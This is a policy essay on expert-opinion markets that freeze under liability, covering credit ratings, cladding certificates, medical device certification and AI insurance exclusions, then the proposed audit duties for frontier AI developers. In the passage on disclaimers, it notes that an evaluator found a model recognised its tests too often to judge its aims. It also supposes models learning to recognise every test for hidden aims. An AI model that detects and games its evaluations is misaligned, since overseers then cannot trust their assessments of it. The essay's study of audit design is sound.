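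The stoppage lasted only days, and ended because the SEC stopped insisting on the agencies' signatures. On 22 July the SEC's staff wrote to Ford that for six months they would not recommend action against issuers who left ratings out of the prospectus. Ford then went ahead with its sale, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. In November the staff extended the relief indefinitely. The agencies were still refusing to sign, and without the relief no issuer could have made a registered offering, according to the SEC's *Response of the Office of Chief Counsel* (2010). More than eleven years later, campaigners were still asking the SEC to withdraw the relief, in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC* (2022).

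The same agencies also rated corporate bonds and faced the same new liability for those ratings, but the disclosure rules were different. Cross (2010), in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*, said on behalf of the SEC's staff that the change in liability had not meaningfully affected the corporate bond market. The agencies were unwilling to sign in both markets because of the liability, but their refusal blocked sales only where a rule required their signature.

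The agencies also kept rating bonds. Fitch said it would continue to publish ratings and research, and it issued a report on Ford's deal before the sale. Investors could therefore still read Fitch's opinion, but they couldn't hold Fitch liable for it as an expert.

A higher fee might have persuaded the agencies to sign. Suppose an agency that is wrong about a $1 billion deal might have to pay $100 million. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, the liability costs the agency $100,000 on average. If the chance is one in 50, it costs $2 million, which is still only 0.2% of the deal, and an issuer might well pay that. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office made a similar argument, saying the SEC should have let the market set a price because "calculating risk of loss is the business of the rating agencies". It also pointed out that the industry had long predicted crushing claims under this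 part of the law, but investors had won no substantial sum under it for 30 years.

The agencies' legal advisers did think the threat was serious. Laurence Tribe and Thomas Goldstein, writing for Moody's, warned the SEC in 2009 that agencies might be unable to prepare ratings under such a burden. But the agencies also had little to lose by waiting. Hardly any issuers used ratings from outside the officially recognised group, so Ford had no alternative, and the SEC was unlikely to leave a large credit market shut for long. The relief came so quickly that nobody found out whether the agencies would have accepted the burden at some price.

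### Flats that surveyors valued at nothing

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people after flames spread through the cladding on its outside walls. Owners of flats in other tall blocks often did not know what was in their walls. An engineer who opens up a wall and identifies every layer still has to judge how the whole wall would behave in a fire.

In December 2018 the government advised the owners of such blocks to check for unsafe cladding and remove it. Lenders soon required proof of safety before approving a mortgage. According to Knight Frank's *The cladding issue* (2021), surveyors began valuing flats at £0 if the block had no certificate, and sales fell through. A year after the government's advice, the surveyors' professional body, RICS, agreed a standard form with other industry groups, called the EWS1 after the external wall system it covers.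 No law required the form, but a buyer whose lender required it could not get the mortgage without it.

The £0 valuation was closer to a disclaimer of opinion than to an estimate, because some buyers were still paying substantial prices for flats. *The anatomy of a shock to residential real estate* (Moktan, Guin and Clarke, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, compares flats with other homes from 2015 to early 2020. Flat prices began to fall relative to those of other homes soon after the fire, and the relative drop had reached 5% to 6% by early 2020. The number of new mortgages barely changed after the fire, but fell abruptly 18 months later, when the government published its advice.

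| New mortgages on flats, compared with other homes, after December 2018 | Approximate fall |
|---|---|
| London, all borrowers | 30–40% |
| Outside London, all borrowers | 10–20% |
| London, first-time buyers | Close to 50% |
| London, people moving from another home they owned | 30% |
| London, the four largest lenders | Up to 40% |
| London, smaller lenders | Nearly 60% |

Total sales of flats fell less sharply, because cash buyers replaced some of the buyers who needed loans. Their share of London flat purchases rose by about five percentage points. Rents rose too, so people were still willing to live in flats. Moktan and colleagues had no data on which blocks were tall or had cladding, so they had to treat every flat as affected. Lending on the suspect blocks must have fallen considerably more than the average.

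In January 2020 new government advice called for checks on buildings of any height, and an estimated 450,000 people whose blocks had no cladding now needed a certificate, according to Knight Frank. In September 2020 sales of flats were 48% lower than a year before and sales of houses 26% lower, according to Sunday Times figures reported by RTÉ. About 30% fewer flats sold than if flat sales had fallen only as much as house sales (52 rather than 74 for every 100 sold the year before).

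Sales in some blocks nearly stopped. The data company PriceHubble compared sales before and after the fire in buildings it had flagged as having cladding problems. In the worst category, sales fell by 85% in Croydon and 82% in Barking and Dagenham, according to News on the Block's *Cladding crisis continues to impact UK housing market*. Average prices in the same buildings fell by 33% and 24%. Sales therefore fell more than twice as steeply as prices, as one would expect in a freeze, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of cladding from other changes in the local market for flats.

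RICS denied that its form had caused the problems with mortgage lending. The dates partly support this, because lending fell a year before the form existed. In *The valuation of high-risk residential buildings and the role of EWS1*, Phillips (2021) blames the government's advice for the initial damage to lending and concludes that the form then made it worse.

### Fire engineers without insurance

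Few people could sign the form for a block with cladding. These blocks fell into category B, which required a chartered or incorporated engineer to decide whether the risk was low enough to leave the wall as it was. By one estimate, nine in ten certified buildings were in that category. Inside Housing reported that the number of chartered fire engineers fell from 291 in July 2020 to 212 about eight months later. Tens of thousands of leaseholders were waiting for a check, and some had heard it might take a decade. The magazine also found buildings with two certificates that gave conflicting grades.

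As in a queue, owners were eager to pay and there weren't enough engineers, but RICS told Inside Housing that the main obstacle to getting more assessors was professional indemnity insurance, which pays when a client or lender sues over bad advice. The average English or Welsh flat in Moktan and colleagues' sales data cost about £293,000, so a block of 100 would be worth about £29 million. An engineer who wrongly passed the wall could face claims far larger than any fee. Without insurance, a competent engineer with free time might still sensibly refuse the work, and training more engineers would not have changed that.

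The government announced an insurance scheme in February 2021 but did not launch it until September 2022. It chose a private insurer to sell the policies and agreed to bear all the losses, with no upper limit. Government actuaries expected losses of about £100 million, according to the ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2022). RICS's notice, *New government backed PII scheme for surveyors conducting EWS1*, gave the scheme a planned life of five years.

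The government's insurance scheme for EWS1 assessors closed after 13 months. Norris (2025), in *Update to Contingent Liability arising from the EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance Scheme*, told Parliament that assessors could by then buy wider cover from private insurers at a competitive price. The scheme had sold fewer policies than the government expected, which reduced the government's maximum possible loss to £70 million. Those policies run for 15 years, so claims may arrive until 2038.

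Norris, the minister responsible for building safety, credits government action with restarting the market. That may be true even though few assessors bought the policies, if the government's willingness to take the risk encouraged private insurers to return. But RICS had said that indemnity insurance was expensive and hard to find in every profession at the time, so cover for fire engineers might have recovered anyway, which would also fit the scheme's low sales.

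Norris also wrote that lenders were relying less on the form, but lenders' figures show little sign of this before the scheme closed. DLUHC's *EWS1 (or equivalent) lender data on mortgage valuations for flats* (2022) reports that lenders required a form for 8% of flat valuations in the summer of 2021, and for 52% of those in buildings of seven storeys or more. A later release, DLUHC's *EWS1 or equivalent lender data on mortgage valuations for flats*, put the overall share at 9% in the last quarter of 2023. These percentages include blocks that already had a certificate, so the number of owners stuck without one could have fallen while the percentage stayed the same.

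Lenders could also lose faith in a single assessor. NatWest and Nationwide withdrew mortgage offers on flats with certificates from the firm Tri Fire after public concern about its work, according to *Institution of Fire Engineers addresses concerns over Tri Fire EWS1 assessments* in International Fire and Safety Journal. Owners who had waited and paid for a certificate found it no longer helped them sell.

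### The queue for medical device certificates

To sell a heart valve or an insulin pump in the European Union, a company needs a certificate from a notified body, a usually private organisation that a national authority has approved to assess medical devices. The EU tightened the rules in 2017, partly because of a scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Manufacturers had to supply stronger clinical evidence, including for many devices already on sale, and notified bodies had to win approval again.

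Several notified bodies stopped certifying devices, and the rest could not keep up with applications. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new rules and had received about 2,000 certificates. Many applicants waited more than a year. Older certificates were due to expire by May 2024, so hospitals risked losing devices they had used safely for years. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others, provided that manufacturers applied in time.

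This was a shortage, because manufacturers and notified bodies could agree on terms, the bodies kept issuing certificates, and approving more bodies helped. Some manufacturers withdrew low-selling devices because certification cost more than the sales would earn, but that is an ordinary effect of a high price and can happen even when both sides agree on how safe the device is.

The notified bodies kept working even though they could be sued and could not be sure how an implant would perform after 20 years in a patient. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland, the German body that had certified the maker of the French implants, had been negligent. Notified bodies may have stayed partly because they have little to sell besides certification, whereas a rating agency that withheld its consent in 2010 could go on selling ratings.

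### Insurers write AI out of their policies

Insurers sell protection rather than opinions, but they have to form an opinion about a risk before they can price it. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional clauses excluding generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest clause removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. It could apply even if a builder had used AI only for a single cost estimate.

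Insurers took up the clauses quickly, at least in their state filings. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an online insurance marketplace, counted no such exclusions in mid-2025 and 4,078 filing records by the end of July 2026, 2,369 of them already in force. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April to use ISO's clauses or their own versions.

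That second title overstates the evidence. A filing lets an insurer use a clause in one state, and the insurer may then attach it to every policy it sells there or to none. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said that the filings were probably a prelude to adoption, but that nobody would know how widely insurers used the clauses until customers renewed their policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

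Insurers are reacting to AI risks despite having seen few claims. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" and that a broad exclusion would create confusion. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping cover available. But Doyle also acknowledged that it is hard to work out how AI losses might add up across many customers.

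An example with invented numbers shows why insurers worry about one AI failure affecting many customers. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance every year of losing $100,000 because of an AI error. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the errors are unrelated, it will hardly ever pay more than about $13 million. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million, but the insurer needs far more capital, and it can learn little from a few quiet years about how likely the $1 billion loss is.

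Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy for AI errors, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that cyber insurers are changing their policies to deal with AI agents that act without instructions. The head of the insurer CFC's American operations told Sellers (2026), in *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them*, that much of the American business is moving to surplus lines, where insurers have more freedom over prices and wording than in the ordinary state-regulated market.

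Rosanes reported in August that no state-approved product replaced the coverage the exclusions removed. By contrast, when ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies years earlier, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. As of late 2026, many general insurers have obtained the right to exclude AI, a smaller specialist market covers some AI risks, and policyholders with older wording may have to argue over whether they are covered. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions.

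This is a partial withdrawal rather than a freeze. General insurers had been covering AI without charging for it because their policies never mentioned it, and some now want to stop. Businesses can mostly keep using AI without cover, unless a customer or a future law requires them to be insured.

Insurance exclusions may affect AI auditors more than most businesses. The Trades Coverage count includes exclusions in errors and omissions policies, the American equivalent of the fire engineers' indemnity insurance. If an auditor passes a model that later causes harm, an insurer could argue that the resulting claim arose out of generative AI. A general professional policy might then exclude the main risk of the auditor's job.

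### Was doubt enough to stop the market?

| | Bond ratings | Fire certificates | Medical devices | AI liability cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the expert could not be sure of | Whether borrowers would repay | How a wall would burn | How a device would perform over many years | How often AI would cause losses, and how many at once |
| Who withdrew first | The agencies | Mortgage lenders, followed by assessors and their insurers | Some notified bodies | General liability insurers |
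| What stopped | New public asset-backed bonds | Many flat sales that needed a mortgage | Nothing completely, but certificates came late | Automatic cover under some policies |
| How long it lasted | Days | Nearly five years, until assessors could buy private insurance | Years | Since January 2026 |
| What ended it | The SEC waived the rule that required the rating | Private insurance returned, and lenders accepted other documents | The EU postponed its deadlines, and more bodies won approval | It has not ended |

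Doubt alone did not stop the two markets that came closest to freezing. Rating agencies had been making unverifiable predictions for decades before 2010. After Grenfell, buyers and lenders had good reason to worry about cladding, but for 18 months their worry lowered prices and hardly affected the number of mortgages. The mortgage freeze of 2007 shows that doubt can halt trade without any change in expert liability. But bond traders were risking their own money, whereas an expert risks mainly a fee and a reputation until somebody can sue.

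Liability made the experts withdraw. The rating agencies lost their exemption from liability and within days refused to sign, and fire engineers avoided issuing certificates when they could not get insurance against mistakes. But liability alone did little to the wider market. In corporate bonds, for example, companies left the ratings out of their documents and kept borrowing.

The damage spread when someone who could block a sale required the opinion. The SEC required it for asset-backed bonds and lenders required it for flats, so a requirement can have this effect without being a law. Cash buyers of flats could ignore the lenders' demand and kept buying.

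Even together, doubt, lawsuits and a legal requirement don't guarantee a freeze. Notified bodies faced all three, and the result was a queue, not a freeze. Accountants are an even closer comparison, because they accept the liability that the rating agencies refused, in the same documents, and companies cannot sell securities to the public without them. Accountants mostly check records of past events against detailed standards, so they can show afterwards that they took due care. Fitch objected that nobody can verify a prediction in this way. Appraisers also accept the liability, though nobody can strictly verify an opinion about what a building is worth, so Fitch's objection isn't conclusive. But appraisers can point to recent sale prices of similar buildings, and an auditor asked whether a new AI model will cause a catastrophe has nothing comparable.

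Auditors who check a developer's practices will therefore probably keep signing opinions, as accountants do, even if they become liable for mistakes. Those who judge hidden aims or catastrophic risk might follow the rating agencies and refuse to sign any formal opinion that a customer or insurer could sue over, while still testing models and publishing what they find.

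## Would a duty to be audited keep the market open?

If a law required developers to buy audits, auditors could still decline to sell them, or could meet the demand with weak reports. In 2010 a rule required issuers to include credit ratings, and the rating agencies still refused to sign.

### What a duty does to the price

In the earlier invented example, a developer would pay at most $0.5 million for tests that catch 20% of unsafe models, and the auditor would accept no less than $8 million. Suppose a law fines the developer $1 million for each day without an audit. A year without one would cost $365 million, so the developer would pay the $8 million and the sale would go ahead.

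A large enough fine for skipping an audit can close almost any gap between what a developer will pay and what an auditor will accept. But a fine can't help if the auditor won't sign at any price, perhaps because no insurer will cover the auditor, or because the auditor thinks the evidence could never support the opinion the law requires.

The duty also affects which audit the developer wants. A developer that must have a report, but whose customers don't care what is in it, will look for the audit that costs it least. The table shows how much better or worse off each audit leaves the developer, compared with having no audit and paying no fine. It assumes the auditor charges the lowest fee it would accept.

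| Audit | If customers charge for the full risk | If customers ignore the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tests catch 90% of unsafe models | Gains $48.5m | Loses $28m |
| Tests catch 20% of unsafe models | Loses $7.5m | Loses $21m |
| Auditor passes every model | Loses $10m | Loses $10m |

The auditor in the last row runs no tests. It must charge $10 million because a tenth of the models it passes are unsafe, and each wrong pass costs it $100 million. If customers charge for risk and know how good each audit is, the developer picks the 90% tests, which it would have bought even without the duty. If customers ignore the risk, it picks the auditor that passes everything. So in this example, the duty adds only audits that find nothing. If the law also protected auditors from lawsuits, those audits would be free.

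How well a duty works therefore depends on what the law says an audit must contain and who may carry it out.

### The White House accord

The audit duty with the nearest deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal requirement, although President Trump called it morally binding.

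The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on them, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports. According to Stan, each company must hire its external auditor by 31 December but has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place. An auditor could therefore start assessing a company's controls a month before the company has settled the standards for them.

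The companies should have little trouble finding someone to hire. Auditors can judge fairly well whether controls work, and the accord doesn't say who counts as a qualified auditor. It also has no rules on conflicts of interest, and Desai warns that a company might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. A commentary by another auditor, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both commentators sell audits, but they are right that an auditor who turns down a badly defined job may lose it to someone less careful.

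If every auditor refused, the company would break a public promise but pay no fine. If an auditor accepted and then issued a disclaimer of opinion, the company would have kept its promise, which was only to hire an auditor. The disclaimer would go to the board committee, and customers might never see it.

### What the states have done

Illinois has gone further. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must publish and annually update a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

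Audits under the Illinois law should sell more easily than opinions on catastrophic risk, because an auditor can compare a developer's conduct with a written framework without deciding whether its models are safe. If no auditor would take a developer on, the developer would seem to be breaking the law through no fault of its own. No one has yet tested whether an audit that ended in a disclaimer would satisfy the annual duty.

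Accounts conflict on the status of California's legislation. The Transparency Coalition, whose staff testified on SB 813 and AB 1405, lists both bills among the measures that states enacted in 2026. But Weil describes a failed California bill that would have protected audited developers from lawsuits, and an early version of SB 813 included such a protection. The two accounts may describe different versions of the bill, since a rewritten one could have passed after the original failed.

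As the Coalition describes them, neither bill requires a developer to buy an audit, so the conflict matters less than it might seem. Under SB 813, a state agency would bring together working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs). AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors and bar anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The register would help a developer's customers find out who an auditor is, but could shrink the supply of auditors at first.

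California also has an older law, SB 53, which lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the law a critical first step but says the state will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". A state can thus require evidence before there are enough people able to check it.

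Virginia and Connecticut have moved more cautiously, with Connecticut choosing a pilot and Virginia a study. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend a law, which legislators may consider in early 2027. A study doesn't require audits, so no developer breaks the law if auditors refuse to work or reach no conclusion. It is therefore a low-risk way to learn whether auditors would apply for licences, but it does not create demand for their work.

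### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill (H.R. 9925) that would require two kinds of audit. The difference between them matters a great deal to whether the market could freeze.

| | Compliance audit | Assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
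| Main question | Has the developer substantially followed its own safety framework? | Has it reduced catastrophic risk enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh that risk? |
| Who may do the work | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO with a federal licence |
| Frequency | Every year | A report at least every six months |
| First recipient of the report | The developer | The developer and the government, at the same time |
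| Protection from lawsuits | None specified | Immunity from most claims over a catastrophe |

In the bill, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers that break the audit rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day. They can pay a compliance auditor, but the fee must not depend on the result.

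The compliance audit is another check of practices. An IVO would have to judge a model's catastrophic risk and weigh its benefits against that risk, so any freeze would probably occur in the market for IVO assessments.

The bill would make that work less legally risky by giving licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO, even for deliberate misconduct, if nobody was hurt. The bill does not give developers the same immunity, so they would still have a financial reason to make their models safer.

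The protection has some strange gaps. The immunity covers only catastrophic risks, so an IVO could apparently still face a claim over an incident that caused $500 million of damage, but not over one that caused $2 billion. An IVO may also hire specialists, who would take on all of its obligations for their part of the assessment, but the immunity clause mentions only licensed IVOs. A small laboratory that tests for hidden aims might therefore refuse the work even if the large firm hiring it was protected.

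Immunity would normally make auditors more lenient, but the licensing rules would have the opposite effect. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. This would give an IVO a strong reason to report every weakness it can find, even minor ones. A developer might then receive a long list of recommendations in which the serious ones are hard to find.

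Some models could be exempt from both audits. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and lets the government raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the duty would not cover them.

The bill has support from both parties but has not yet passed. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits, and that it had never before supported a federal audit mandate. The House referred the bill to two committees when Representative Jay Obernolte introduced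 it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### If no auditor accepts the work

The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of IVOs only at the beginning. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the government first licensing one "with capacity to accept an engagement", so the duty would never begin if none qualified.

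A duty to be audited could easily fail to open the market, because the government might not license any auditors. Before granting a licence, it would have to find every element of the applicant's plan adequate to ensure that the models it assessed met the standard for catastrophic risk. An official who took this literally might conclude that no existing method was good enough. The market would then never open, even though no developer had broken the law and no auditor had refused a client.

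Once the government had licensed an IVO, the opposite problem could follow. Suppose the first IVO has enough staff for two clients, but five developers need an assessment. The deadline would apply to all five. If no other IVO appeared within the year, three developers would face fines of up to $1 million a day, even if they had offered generous fees. The audit sections contain no exception for a developer that every auditor has turned down. The Attorney General may choose whether to sue and could be lenient, but a developer could not count on that.

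IVOs could also lose their licences later, because the government would have to revoke a licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. If new models learned to recognise every current test for hidden aims, several IVOs could lose their licences at once. Developers would still have a duty to be audited, because the deadline runs from the first licence, however many IVOs are still in business.

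The bill does let the government order a licensed IVO to prepare a report, even a reluctant one, for instance after a serious incident. An IVO that objected strongly enough could presumably give up its licence, so this power would work best on those that earned most of their income from assessments.

The duty to have a compliance audit would begin a year after the bill became law or 90 days after a developer first qualified as large, whichever was later. It would begin then whether or not auditors were available, but this is less worrying because many more firms could do the work.

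The bill would also require an annual report to Congress on the market for IVOs, including how many there were, whether they could meet demand and what kept others out. The report would help Congress spot a queue for audits. Congress would also need to know how often IVOs declined a client and why in order to spot a freeze, and the bill does not specifically require that information.

Passing the bill could even create a gap in the duty to be audited. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers for third-party auditing, and names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. If Illinois lost its audit requirement when the federal bill became law, some developers might go a year without a legal duty to be audited, and the wait for an IVO assessment would be even longer.

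The European Union has dealt with the missing auditor more directly. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign it. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. They may skip this testing if a model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process.

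Developers may also skip it if they start searching early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

This prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every new model, but it could also reward a developer for making an unattractive offer. Suppose a developer offers evaluators three days of access, no right to publish and full liability for mistakes. If nobody replies, the developer has shown only that nobody wanted the job on those terms. To tell a real shortage from a sham search, the regulator would have to see the offer and ask evaluators why they turned it down.

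### If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion

A disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no opinion, is harder to provide for in law than the lack of an auditor, because the audit has still taken place. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A workable law therefore has to provide for some audits ending without an answer.

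The FRONTIER Act's audit sections do not mention disclaimers. A compliance auditor must describe whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, and the lead auditor must certify the results. An auditor who could not tell whether the developer had complied could not write that description. The developer would have hired an auditor, as the bill requires, but would not have a complete report. It is unclear whether the developer would face a fine.

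An IVO would have more room to express doubt. It would have to report any limits on its access and on its ability to assess thoroughly. Apollo Research could have truthfully reported that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised its tests too often for Apollo to judge the model's aims. But the IVO would also have to assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough. The developer would have two weeks to respond to any recommendations, and a week later the IVO would have to sign an opinion on whether that response was adequate to "ensure" an acceptable result.

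An honest IVO that could not tell might feel obliged to answer no, because it could not say that anything had been ensured. The wording could thus turn a disclaimer into something close to an adverse opinion. That would give developers more reason to provide the access and time IVOs need, but it would also penalise a developer that had provided everything if the available tests were inadequate.

Even an adverse opinion would not automatically stop a release. The government could restrict a model only after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, though a preliminary finding would be enough for an order lasting up to 45 days. An auditor's statement that it did not know would be weak support for either finding. The government could order another assessment, but if the first IVO had failed because the science was inadequate, a second one would probably fail too.

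Financial law is stricter. If an auditor disclaims an opinion on a listed American company's annual accounts, the company has not met its duty to file audited accounts and can eventually be delisted. Companies therefore work hard to avoid disclaimers. The rule is reasonable for accounts because a company can usually fix the problem by finding the missing records.

For frontier AI, the same rule would make a release depend on an opinion that perhaps nobody could honestly give. Developers would press auditors to reach some conclusion, or narrow the audit until a conclusion was possible. If a disclaimer always satisfied the duty, however, a developer that feared an adverse opinion could start the audit too late or withhold important records, then publish the resulting disclaimer as proof that it had obeyed the law.

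The response to a disclaimer should depend on the reason for it. If the developer withheld records, treating the audit as a breach gives it a reason to hand them over. If the tests themselves were too weak, a fine would achieve little, and limiting how the developer may use the model would make more sense. The EU code takes a similar approach by instructing developers to leave a safety margin for the limits of their risk assessments, but the developer makes the first decision about the size of that margin.

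### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell job applicants about the tool.

The audit is simpler than an assessment of a frontier model. The auditor mainly calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the ratio in court.

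For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers in the law's early months. They found audit reports from only 18 employers, or about 5%, and the required notice to applicants from only 13. Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The duty applies only if a tool replaces human judgment or weighs heavily in the decision, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit might use no such tool, might think that its recruiters make the real decisions, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The good ratios may mean that the tools were fair, or that employers with bad results decided that the law did not cover them.

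The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The city's information line also failed to direct 75% of the staff's test calls correctly.

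The law produced few published audits because employers could decide that it didn't apply to them, and the city seldom checked. The penalties were also small, at most $1,500 per violation, although each day counted as a separate violation. Auditors' doubts about their conclusions can't explain much of the shortage, because the audits consisted mostly of arithmetic.

A federal duty on frontier developers would be easier to enforce in some ways. Only a handful of companies spend enough to qualify, and the FRONTIER Act would require them to register with the government, which would publish their names. Anyone could then see which listed companies had not published an audit. The maximum daily fine would also be hundreds of times larger than New York's.

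But each developer would still write the framework that its compliance auditor checked it against, subject to minimum requirements set by the government. A promise to pause a release if a model passes a stated test score is easy to audit, but a developer could instead promise to take "appropriate measures", which is much easier to keep. The comptroller found New York's missing violations by reviewing the same companies again. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order a similar check of an IVO's findings, but it includes no equivalent power to have a compliance audit repeated.

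## What ended earlier freezes, and would it work for AI audits?

Requiring developers to buy audits gives them a reason to pay, but it doesn't help auditors judge the models. American officials had a similar problem in 2008. They could give banks money, but that alone wouldn't help anyone work out what mortgage securities were worth. Between September 2008 and May 2009 they tried several remedies, each aimed at a different obstacle.

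### The plan to buy toxic assets

In September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion, mainly to buy troubled mortgage assets from banks. According to Swagel (2009), a senior Treasury economist during the crisis, American firms held about $1 trillion of whole loans and another $1 trillion of mortgage securities and similar products. Officials hoped that large, regular purchases would reveal prices that both buyers and sellers could accept.

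The Treasury planned to use reverse auctions, in which owners compete to sell and the buyer takes the lowest offers. The risk was that it would buy the worst securities, because their owners could accept the lowest prices. Academic experts helped the Treasury design auctions that compared different securities fairly, but Swagel writes that this could reduce this adverse selection but not eliminate it.

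Economists also argued about what the Treasury should pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Auction Basics* explains that buying near current market prices would cost taxpayers little but might not add much to the banks' capital. Critics concluded that the plan could work only if the Treasury overpaid. Swagel replies that news of the plan had raised market prices, so a bank that sold at the new price would be better off than before.

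The Treasury never held an auction. Its staff had the system nearly ready by late October, but thought the first sale, in December, might be worth only a few hundred million dollars. Later sales would probably have reached $5 billion to $10 billion a month. Officials thought they needed to spend at least $200 billion to make a difference, which would have taken 20 to 40 months at that pace. Some, Swagel recalls, also saw the plan as "a big science project" and feared that low auction prices would make other companies look insolvent.

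### Capital for the banks and cheap loans for buyers

Credit markets got worse while Congress debated, and the Treasury decided to buy shares in banks first. On 13 October it persuaded nine of the largest banks to accept $125 billion of the $250 billion it set aside for this. In return it received preferred shares, which paid a fixed dividend of 5% a year, rising to 9% after five years, but carried no ordinary vote. A month later the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, dropped the asset purchases. He said in *Remarks by Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr. on Financial Rescue Package* that they would have taken time and would not have been enough.

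New capital can weaken a seller's strike. In the earlier example, a bank's shareholders refused 70 for an asset worth either 100 or 30, because the bank owed 80 and its creditors would have taken the whole price. With 50 of new capital, the bank can repay its debt whichever value the asset turns out to have. Old and new shareholders together would then have 40 if the bank sold at 70, compared with an average of 35 if it waited, so they should sell.

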